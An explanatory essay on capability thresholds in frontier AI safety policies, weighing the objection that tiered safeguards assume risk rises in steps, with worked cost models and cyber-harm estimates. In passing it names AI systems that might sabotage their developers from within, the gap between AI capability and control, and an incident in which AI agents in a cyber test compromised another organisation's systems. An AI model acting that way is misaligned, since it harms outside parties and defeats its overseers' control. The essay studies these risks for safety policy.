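# Capability Thresholds in AI Safety Policies and Whether They Assume That Danger Comes in Steps

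## How capability thresholds trigger safeguards

A capability threshold is a named level of ability in an AI model, such as being able to talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, that triggers stronger safeguards. Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published safety policies built on such thresholds in 2023 and 2024. Critics object that these policies assume danger rises in steps, when it may rise smoothly. However, only some parts of the policies need danger to rise in steps.

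The basic part is the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea a year earlier, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It overlaps with the companies' policies but doesn't copy any of them, because he wanted a version without the commercial and legal concerns that shape corporate documents.

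### One commitment from start to finish

The risk in Karnofsky's example is that a model could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Only a small share of people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of them would want to. A sufficiently capable model would make expert advice available to anyone who could use the model.

The developer begins by naming the capability of concern, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In this example, it is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively and give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's notes specify that the actor probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. They add that a "substantial chance" might mean anything above 10 percent. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as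 catastrophic but offers the deaths and economic losses of the Covid-19 pandemic as a reference point.

The developer must then use tests called evaluations to find out how close a model is to the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, one group of determined novices would attempt the whole task with the model's help, and a control group would use only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, most obviously because it would involve making and releasing weapons. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that use harmless stand-ins. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, which shows where in the process advice matters most. Both methods take a lot of time and money, and in 2024 most evaluations were much simpler, often sets of questions about chemistry or biology.

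These simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them would probably make a poor adviser, but one that does well may or may not make a good one. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a safety buffer by acting when the results put a model near the tripwire, without waiting for clear proof that it has reached it.

The "then" half of the commitment covers both the use of the model and its theft. Safeguards on use must reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice out of the model. Developers can train the model to refuse, have other AI systems monitor requests, or try to remove the relevant knowledge. A "red team" then tries to defeat these measures, and the developer accepts them only if the team fails. Safeguards against theft must make terrorists highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers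 that make the model work. Even refusal training that works perfectly offers little protection after a theft, because anyone who holds the weights can undo it.

In Karnofsky's version, if the safeguards are not ready, the developer should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development as soon as there are signs that the tripwire is close. The commitment would be much weaker without this clause, because a developer could find the capability, report it and carry on.

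Delay is also the part that burdens a company most, as recent events at Anthropic suggest. In November 2026 the company put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment, security and related projects, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It kept its smaller-scale research going, which will recover some of the lost time. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic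 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had separately paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, so it is not a clear example of an if-then commitment at work, but it gives some idea of how far keeping one could set a company back.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Arguments about thresholds often conflate four things that can change independently: what a model can do, what the tests show, how much harm to expect, and how strong the safeguards are.

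A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, but the developer has to infer that from evidence such as test results, which can mislead. A model can look weaker than it is if the testers prompt it badly or give it too few tools, and stronger than it is if it has memorised similar problems from its training data. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, though it judged the resulting risk to be low. In February 2026 the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

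Expected harm is different again. It is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over outcomes:

H = Σ pᵢ(c, s, w) × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the severity of outcome i, and pᵢ is its probability, which depends on the model's capability c, the safeguards s and the state of the outside world w. The state of the world matters a lot in the weapons example. As Karnofsky points out, tight enough controls on precursor materials and DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. A model with the same capabilities would then carry much less risk.

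METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how a model could cross a capability threshold while the risk of harm is still low. The threshold concerned AI speeding up AI research itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent because the threshold was meant to give an early warning, while the risk was still low.

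Safeguards are the only quantity that a tiered policy makes stepwise by design. Below the threshold T, the developer applies one set of measures, s₀. Once the evidence about capability reaches T, it applies a stronger set, s₁. This rule doesn't require capability, c, or harm, H, to jump at T. Capability might rise smoothly from one model to the next or jump suddenly, and harm might follow it closely or hardly at all.

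Karnofsky uses 10 percent as an illustrative threshold. Suppose one model gives a novice a 9 percent chance of success and its successor gives an 11 percent chance. With safeguards held fixed, the expected harm from that novice rises by a little over a fifth. But the safeguards that the commitment requires change completely. If the new safeguards work, expected harm should fall once the developer applies them, so any sudden change in harm at the threshold would come from the policy itself.

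### Thresholds and tiers

A threshold is a condition that triggers a tier, which is a package of safeguards that all apply once a model meets the condition. The best-known tiers are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines as sets of technical and operational measures. ASL-3, for example, combined a security standard against the theft of model weights with a deployment standard against misuse.

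Capability thresholds and tiers of safeguards are different things, though people often treat them as one, as Anthropic did at first. Its 2023 policy used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, so a model could itself belong to a level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company later separated the two. From October 2024, the term covered only groups of safeguards, and separate "Capability Thresholds" determined when each group applied. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the evaluations for the next level by the time it had built models at the current one, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

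In practice, too, thresholds and tiers did not match one to one. By May 2025, the thresholds for help with weapons and for automating AI research both corresponded to the ASL-3 security standard. The threat behind the weapons threshold was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model, while the threat behind the research threshold was mostly that AI systems might sabotage the company from within. In 2024, Anthropic had also turned its old threshold for autonomous replication (roughly, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) into a "checkpoint." Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to a higher tier.

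The distinction matters for the staircase objection because someone can object to bundling safeguards without objecting to thresholds. A developer could keep every threshold and attach a different set of safeguards to each, or add lower thresholds that trigger milder measures. Such a policy would have more and smaller steps than a tiered policy.

### Where the policies came from, and which are in force

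In 2023 METR, with Karnofsky's help, made the public case for what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first version of its own that September, and modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original design as pairing capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

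OpenAI's Preparedness Framework based its thresholds partly on the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas Anthropic based its own on capability. In the early version that Karnofsky discusses, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It could not deploy a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored "critical".

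Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework returned to thresholds based on capability, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. It listed possible safeguards but did not specify in advance which would apply at each level, leaving the company to decide case by case.

Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write similar frameworks. Their pledge defines thresholds in terms of risk. Signatories would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable," and would monitor how close their models were to those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such company frameworks in their laws.

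The newest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It was still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August risk report. The policy still has capability thresholds, but since a rewrite announced in February 2026, it has asked for strong arguments that a model is safe instead of listing fixed controls for future levels. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has in place. OpenAI replaced its early framework with a second version in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published a third version of its own that September.

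Zinner reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold for automated research in its current policy. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. One of his proposals would put the if-then commitment into law. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, government agencies could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

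## The objection that tiers misdescribe a continuous risk

The staircase objection is easier to assess as a list of steps:

1. Safeguards should match the risk.
2. Under a tiered policy, safeguards jump when a model reaches a named level of capability.
3. A tiered policy therefore implies that risk jumps at that level.
4. In fact, risk rises continuously as models become more capable.
5. The policy is therefore wrong about risk.

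Developers accept that safeguards should match the risk. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that risk governance should be "proportional." A tiered policy matches safeguards to risk in the weak sense that a riskier model never has weaker safeguards than a safer one. It fails only the stronger requirement that every small increase in risk should bring a small increase in safeguards.

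Safeguards do generally jump between tiers, though less sharply than a strict system of tiers would suggest. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 deployment standard to vary with the setting. Models open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, while internal use and trusted users needed access controls and monitoring instead. The company's 2026 recommendations for the industry are more gradual still on the risk that AI systems might sabotage the organisations that rely on them. Under these, a developer's argument for safety can be fairly simple while the risk is merely plausible, but must become more elaborate as the risk gets harder to rule out.

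### From stepped safeguards to stepped risk

The argument wrongly infers from a tiered response that the people who designed it believe the risk itself comes in tiers. People often draw sharp lines across things they know to be continuous. Criminal law has many examples, and *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber 2021) describes one about reckless driving. A driver just over the alcohol limit who fails to stop completely and kills a pedestrian might be charged with manslaughter. A driver at three times the limit, speeding in the wrong direction, might be charged with murder. An Alabama appeals court that Kolber cites called the difference between the two crimes "one of degree, not kind," but courts still draw a line between them.

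AI developers can also use tiers while expecting gradual change. Google DeepMind sorts dangerous abilities into Critical Capability Levels, yet its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Even a critic, the philosopher Kasirzadeh, took Anthropic's first policy, which was also tiered, to assume that a model's potential for catastrophe grows in proportion to its capabilities (*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, 2024).

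The objection has some basis in how people have written about levels. Anthropic's 2023 policy assigned levels to models themselves, and according to Kasirzadeh's summary, an ASL-2 model had no capabilities likely to cause a catastrophe. A reader could easily conclude that danger began at ASL-3. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise presents capability thresholds as a way to sort risks into levels by their potential impact. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, has since called it a mistake to imagine a single "risk line."

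A more careful critic can drop the claim about belief and object to the response itself, as Kolber does for law. He calls a relationship smooth when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is bumpy when a gradual change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. If a smooth rule is slightly misplaced, the result is slightly wrong, but the same small error in a bumpy rule can send someone to prison for decades. Kolber's earlier article, *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), accepted that the law must draw lines but argued that they "need not have such dramatic effects." Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* also finds bumpy relationships throughout criminal law, despite the law's ideal of proportionality.

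The forum post *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* proposes replacing brackets with continuous functions. One of its examples is US federal law on cocaine trafficking, which sets a mandatory minimum sentence of five years for 500 grams but none for 499.

Stepped safeguards can be the best response to an AI risk that rises smoothly. Whether they are depends on what the safeguards cost and how badly developers might misjudge the risk.

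### Whether danger really rises smoothly

The premise that risk rises continuously itself needs support. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that AI capabilities will not jump sharply relative to the resources put into them, partly because large jumps are rare in the history of technology. But progress could still be very fast in calendar time if those resources grew quickly. Harm also need not rise smoothly with capability, since a novice who can complete only nine of the ten steps in making a weapon still cannot make one.

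A payoff threshold is a point at which harm jumps regardless of what anyone has agreed, whereas a declared line is a point that people have chosen, whether or not harm jumps there.

Automated AI research is the best candidate for a payoff threshold in the current policies. Anthropic intends its threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. The company warns that all the other threats it tracks could then develop very quickly. One of its tests is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If better algorithms and more computing power together used to give a ninefold gain each year, doubling the pace would give about an 81-fold gain.

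Even here, Anthropic had to choose a point on a continuous scale, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define. In July 2026 it clarified that a constant rate of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Harm may jump somewhere near this threshold, but nobody knows that it jumps exactly there. There is even less reason to think that harm jumps at the weapons threshold. Karnofsky gave 10 percent only as an example of a "substantial chance," and his account would work just as well with 9 percent.

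Danger can also become serious without any jump. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines a gap between AI capability and the capacity to control it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens, even if both grow smoothly. The paper adds that a widening gap does not show that control is already inadequate or that a catastrophe will follow. So a critic who shows that growth is smooth has not yet shown how much danger there is or whether safeguards can keep up.

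### No natural levels

Three narrower objections do not depend on the claim that developers believe risk rises in jumps. The simplest is that the levels have no natural boundaries, so developers have to invent them. Anthropic has conceded much of this. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company promised in 2023 to define both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before it trained ASL-3 models. Anthropic dropped the promise about evaluations in March 2025, explaining in its changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels."

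Anthropic's changelog entry supports the critics more directly than any other admission from inside a company, but it is narrower than it may sound. The word "grouped" matters because a single numbered level describes a model well only if the abilities relevant to weapons, research and autonomy arrive together. In practice, a model might be close to automating research while offering little help to a state weapons programme. Anthropic was giving up the idea that models reach the thresholds in different fields together. The entry does not address whether danger jumps within any one field.

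Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The same update split the threshold for automating research in two, one for doing the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically accelerating progress, and added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company no longer used levels to describe the danger, but it still grouped its safeguards into them.

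This change removed a useful deadline, since the old promise had required Anthropic to prepare for the next stage before reaching it. Anthropic could have kept the deadline by attaching it to particular thresholds, without assuming that danger comes in natural levels. Obsolete reported that Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly flag the removal, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, which was true, but the detailed warning-sign evaluations it had promised were still missing.

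One legal reply to the complaint that levels are invented is that speed limits are arbitrary too. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that nothing special happens at 66 miles per hour when the limit is 65. Characteristics are "more often continuous than binary," and governments set limits anyway. Thresholds help keep a law proportionate by confining it to the cases that warrant it, but they go out of date, so lawmakers need a way to update them. The two lawyers were mainly discussing which models a law should cover, often based on the computing power used in training, but their reasoning also applies to capability thresholds.

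The reply succeeds against this version of the objection. A limit of 65 may be no better than one of 66, but it is much better than no limit. However, speed is easier to measure accurately than AI capabilities, and the consequences of just exceeding a speed limit are smaller. A driver caught at 66 can expect a fine at most, whereas crossing one of Anthropic's higher thresholds could, under its old policy, have halted the company's development of new models. Arnold and Bernardo accept that capabilities are harder to measure and define than computing power, though they think capabilities track risk better.

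### A label for a quantity nobody has measured

Kasirzadeh's critique is about measurement. Social scientists often estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as the risk that an offender will commit another crime, from things they can observe, such as criminal history. She treats Anthropic's first policy as a measurement model of the same kind. The hidden quantity is catastrophic risk, and the evidence includes an AI model's capabilities, its test results, the setting in which people will use it and red-team findings. The developer uses this evidence to assign the model an AI Safety Level, which Kasirzadeh calls an "ordinal representation" of the underlying risk.

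An ordinal scale puts things in order without giving the distances between them. It tells us that an ASL-3 model is riskier than an ASL-2 model, but not by how much. If r is the underlying risk and t₂ and t₃ are the boundaries of a level, a model belongs to that level whenever:

t₂ ≤ r < t₃

Two models near opposite ends of this range get the same label, while two models just either side of t₃ get different ones.

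Such a label can still be useful if it reflects the actual risk and if different evaluators would give the same model the same label. Kasirzadeh doubted that Anthropic's levels met either condition. Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and real attackers may do better. The policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, but did not justify those figures. She worried that a developer could argue for a higher figure to keep its system in a lower level. She also objected that the levels had no upper limit, unlike the four biosafety levels on which Anthropic had loosely modelled them. This could give the false impression that safeguards can always keep pace with capabilities.

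Later assessments found similar gaps elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, a statement of how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition. It was therefore unclear how much risk a model at a threshold would pose.

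*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that a risk threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has met it. Evaluators would struggle to reach that agreement with company thresholds. Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated," and METR said in its 2026 review only that it was plausible that the company's models had crossed the research threshold.

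Measurement errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose tests can estimate a novice's chance of making a weapon only to within three percentage points. A model that gives the novice a 9 percent chance will be hard to tell apart from one that gives an 11 percent chance, and either could be placed on the wrong side of a 10 percent threshold. The error is small, but under a tiered policy it can change the entire set of safeguards, which is Kolber's complaint about bumpy rules.

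Later versions of Anthropic's policy addressed parts of the critique. In October 2024, Anthropic redefined "ASL" to mean only a set of safeguards, so the capability thresholds now have to serve as the measure of a model's risk. In the same update, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This probably helps validity, because evaluators can use the best evidence available, but it may hurt reliability, because two evaluators could build their cases quite differently.

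The current policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives no figures. This removes an unjustified number but leaves evaluators without one to apply. The policy also drops the open-ended series of levels, and GovAI notes that the 2026 rewrite specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability. Outside review could catch a model that Anthropic had judged too leniently, but the policy requires it only when a model has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted its risk report, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

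This critique is stronger than the complaint about natural levels, and the speed-limit reply doesn't answer it. But it gives little reason to abolish tiers. Kasirzadeh herself suggested keeping the higher levels and setting their thresholds more cautiously, with a larger safety buffer, longer testing and a staged release. A continuous function would reduce the effect of measurement errors, but it would also require measuring a model's danger more finely than anyone yet can.

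### Harm that stays below the lowest line

Total harm depends on a model's capabilities, how many people use it, and what they use it for. Suppose 100 people each try to make a weapon with a model that gives them a 9 percent chance of success. On average, nine will succeed. If 20 people try with a model that gives them an 11 percent chance, about two will succeed. With a threshold of 10 percent, only the second model triggers stronger safeguards, although the first leads to about four times as many weapons.

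A developer can narrow this gap by adding lower thresholds with milder consequences. Anthropic says this may be sensible for automated research. But lower thresholds do little about harm that builds up across many small incidents, as Karnofsky acknowledged in his Carnegie Endowment primer. If-then commitments mainly suit risks that people can feasibly prevent, rather than risks they can only respond to. Risks that accumulate may be too hard to anticipate, he wrote, and the best approach may be to watch for dangerous trends and react to them.

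Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that harm of this kind could eventually threaten civilisation. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock makes it collapse. Her main example is an imagined 2040 in which AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has spread through democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse, and all of this could happen without any single model crossing a capability threshold.

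*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to everyday conversations with AI, where harm may develop through repeated use without any single event clearly breaking a rule. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about AI safety consider too narrow a range of causes.

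The same problem can arise within the risks that company policies do cover. In her critique of Anthropic, Kasirzadeh warned that a family of models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might exceed it together. Attackers might also combine several models that are safe individually. A policy that checks each model separately doesn't limit their combined risk. Anthropic's newer risk reports partly address this, because they cover all its publicly deployed models and must assess the overall risk.

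This objection is the hardest of the three to answer by improving the thresholds, but it shows only that they are incomplete. Anthropic says its policy focuses on catastrophic risks, while its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. The policy would mislead people only if they treated falling below every threshold as proof that a model was harmless. The argument that smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe is also still speculative, since it rests largely on Kasirzadeh's thought experiment and on comparisons with climate change, financial markets and power grids.

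Kasirzadeh's account also includes sudden jumps in danger, because she expects complex societies to have tipping points, where one more small disturbance causes an abrupt collapse, much as glass shatters under increasing pressure. Harm would then jump because of the state of society, even if AI capabilities had risen gradually. She does not try to locate these points, but she suggests that setting critical thresholds for social risks would take formal risk assessment, historical evidence, expert consensus and regular monitoring. This approach would still rely on thresholds, but they would apply to the condition of society.

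## Why stepped safeguards can suit a smoothly rising risk

A developer can have good reason to strengthen its safeguards in one jump even when danger rises smoothly, because some safeguards are of little use in part. An invented example makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose an AI model with capability c causes expected harm of

H(c) = 2ᶜ million dollars a year

In an example with illustrative figures, harm rises smoothly and doubles with each extra unit of capability. The developer can buy one package of safeguards, which costs 40 million dollars a year and prevents 80 percent of the harm. Half the package would prevent none of it.

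The package cuts the harm society bears from H to 0.2H but costs 40 million dollars a year, so the total burden with it is 0.2H + 40. The package is worth buying once the harm it prevents, 0.8H, exceeds 40, which happens when H passes 50 million dollars a year, at a c of about 5.6. At that point, the best choice switches from no safeguards to the whole package.

The remaining harm drops at the threshold from 50 million to 10 million, but the total cost to society doesn't jump, because the developer pays 40 million to prevent 40 million of harm. The two options are about equally good near the threshold, so placing it slightly wrong wastes very little. This partly answers Kolber's complaint about bumpy rules.

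Larger errors do matter, and acting late is worse than acting early. If the developer is one unit late, harm has reached 100 million a year. The package would prevent 80 million of that for 40 million, so by then the developer is forgoing a net gain of 40 million a year. If the developer is one unit early, harm is only 25 million a year, and spending 40 million to prevent 20 million wastes 20 million a year. At two units, the loss from acting late is 120 million a year and the waste from acting early is 30 million. That waste can never exceed the price of the package, but the loss from acting late keeps growing.

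### If safeguards work like a dial

Now suppose the developer can set the strength of its safeguards, s, anywhere between 0 and 1. Safeguards of strength s prevent a share s of the harm and cost 50s² million dollars a year, so the first bit of protection is cheap and the last bit is expensive. The total cost to society, in millions, is

H(1 − s) + 50s²

This is lowest when s = H/100. The best strength rises smoothly with harm, from 0.1 at 10 million a year to 0.5 at 50 million and full strength at 100 million. A developer with safeguards like these has no reason to wait for a threshold and then do everything at once. The critics are right about this case, and the advice to replace brackets with continuous functions would be good.

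The harm curve is the same in both versions of the example, so its shape alone doesn't determine whether safeguards should rise in steps. Steps make sense when safeguards can't be adopted in part, or when each change takes a fixed amount of money or effort regardless of its size.

Fixed costs matter because even a dial takes work to adjust. Each tier needs its own threshold, tests and trained staff, so a developer might reasonably settle for a few fixed strengths. The loss from doing so is easy to calculate. Setting the dial away from its ideal position costs 50 million dollars times the square of the gap. Suppose the developer divides the range into n equal tiers and uses the middle strength in each. If the ideal strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average squared gap is 1/(12n²), and the average loss in millions of dollars a year is

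50/(12n²) = 100/(24n²)

Perfectly tuned safeguards would save society an average of 16.7 million a year compared with having none. Even a few tiers would keep most of that saving.

| Number of tiers | Strengths used | Average loss (million dollars a year) | Share of the possible saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.0 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 0.26 | 98% |

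Doubling the number of tiers cuts the loss by three quarters, so adding more tiers soon brings little benefit. If each tier cost half a million dollars a year to run, three would be the best number in this example, because a fourth would cost more than it saved.

Equal spacing is a simplification. If capability rises steadily, harm takes as long to go from 12.5 million to 25 million as from 50 million to 100 million, so a developer would do better with tiers somewhat closer together at the low end. There is also no consensus on how many thresholds real policies should have. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* found that participants in a public consultation generally wanted several types of threshold but disagreed on how many there should be.

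### Which real safeguards come in lumps

A tier might combine tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, as in an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of these safeguards are much easier to adjust than others.

OpenAI prepared both kinds of safeguards for its model Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

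Several of the safeguards that followed can be adjusted gradually. OpenAI made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher-risk. It planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. It also expected its monitors to interrupt some legitimate work at first, and said it would keep calibrating them. Refusals also vary in strength. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

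Securing the training systems happened in larger steps. After AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised another organisation's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks to isolate its training infrastructure, tighten network controls and expand monitoring. Isolation is a good candidate for an indivisible safeguard, since a network with one unguarded exit may be little safer than one with several. But OpenAI could still vary how much work it paused. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and kept some larger training runs on hold for longer, restarting one of them on August 28.

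Releasing a model's weights to the public is closer to a yes-or-no decision, because a developer can tighten the rules for a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

A single set of tiers for all safeguards is probably too crude. A developer could use a few large steps for the security of its weights and training systems, and many smaller ones for refusals, monitoring and access. Anthropic moved in this direction when it let its ASL-3 deployment standard vary with the setting.

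### Working back from acceptable harm

In the invented example, the capability threshold comes from an estimate of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies set real thresholds in a similar way. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under one of the strictest, used in US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

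They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use these to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This indirect approach is necessary because risk is what people care about, but capabilities are much easier to test.

To turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to actual harm. The threshold is the capability level at which estimated risk would pass the limit. In the invented example, the limit is 50 million dollars a year and the estimated risk at capability c is 2ᶜ million dollars a year, so the threshold is about 5.6.

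The weak point is the risk model. If harm were ten times higher than the developer thought, the threshold should be about 3.3 units lower, because each doubling of harm lowers it by one unit. AI risk estimates could easily be wrong by that much, because there is little data on past incidents and because companies, which know about capabilities, know less than governments about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax under its risk estimate if it has good reason to distrust that estimate.

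Some researchers see advantages even in imperfect risk thresholds. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Measuring different dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps a company treat them consistently. But a company that can no longer adjust the limit may be tempted to adjust its risk estimates instead, so the researchers suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

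Other industries also offer a compromise, with fixed limits and safety effort that can vary continuously between them. In Britain's nuclear industry, the annual risk of death to a member of the public from a single plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must usually keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

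Someone still has to choose the limits. Koessler and colleagues list three difficult choices: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty. Limits vary widely between industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have not agreed on tolerable levels of risk for AI, and they argue that the choice needs democratic deliberation.

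Companies may have to choose before that happens. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions.

### Putting numbers on cyber risk

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this approach into minimum thresholds that every company could share, since companies word their own differently. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) pursued a similar goal with Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others.

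For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They want only the harm that AI adds, so they subtract what would have happened without it and sum over all types of attack.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year. They divide this among ten types of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimate how much harm a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 percent more, or 5,000, with the model. They assume that 60 percent of these extra attempts succeed and that each success costs 4 million dollars, which adds 12 billion dollars of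 harm a year. Across all ten types, the added harm is 67.9 billion dollars.

They then multiply the harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The reference point is a public API, which lets any customer send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Type of release | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
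| Public API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users varies because identity checks should stop most low-skilled criminals, while a government's hackers could pose as legitimate customers. To reduce the added harm to 1 billion dollars a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. In these figures, safety filters fall far short of that cut, but vetting comes close. If the figures are roughly right, restricting access is less gradual than it looks, because most of the benefit comes from the single move to vetted users.

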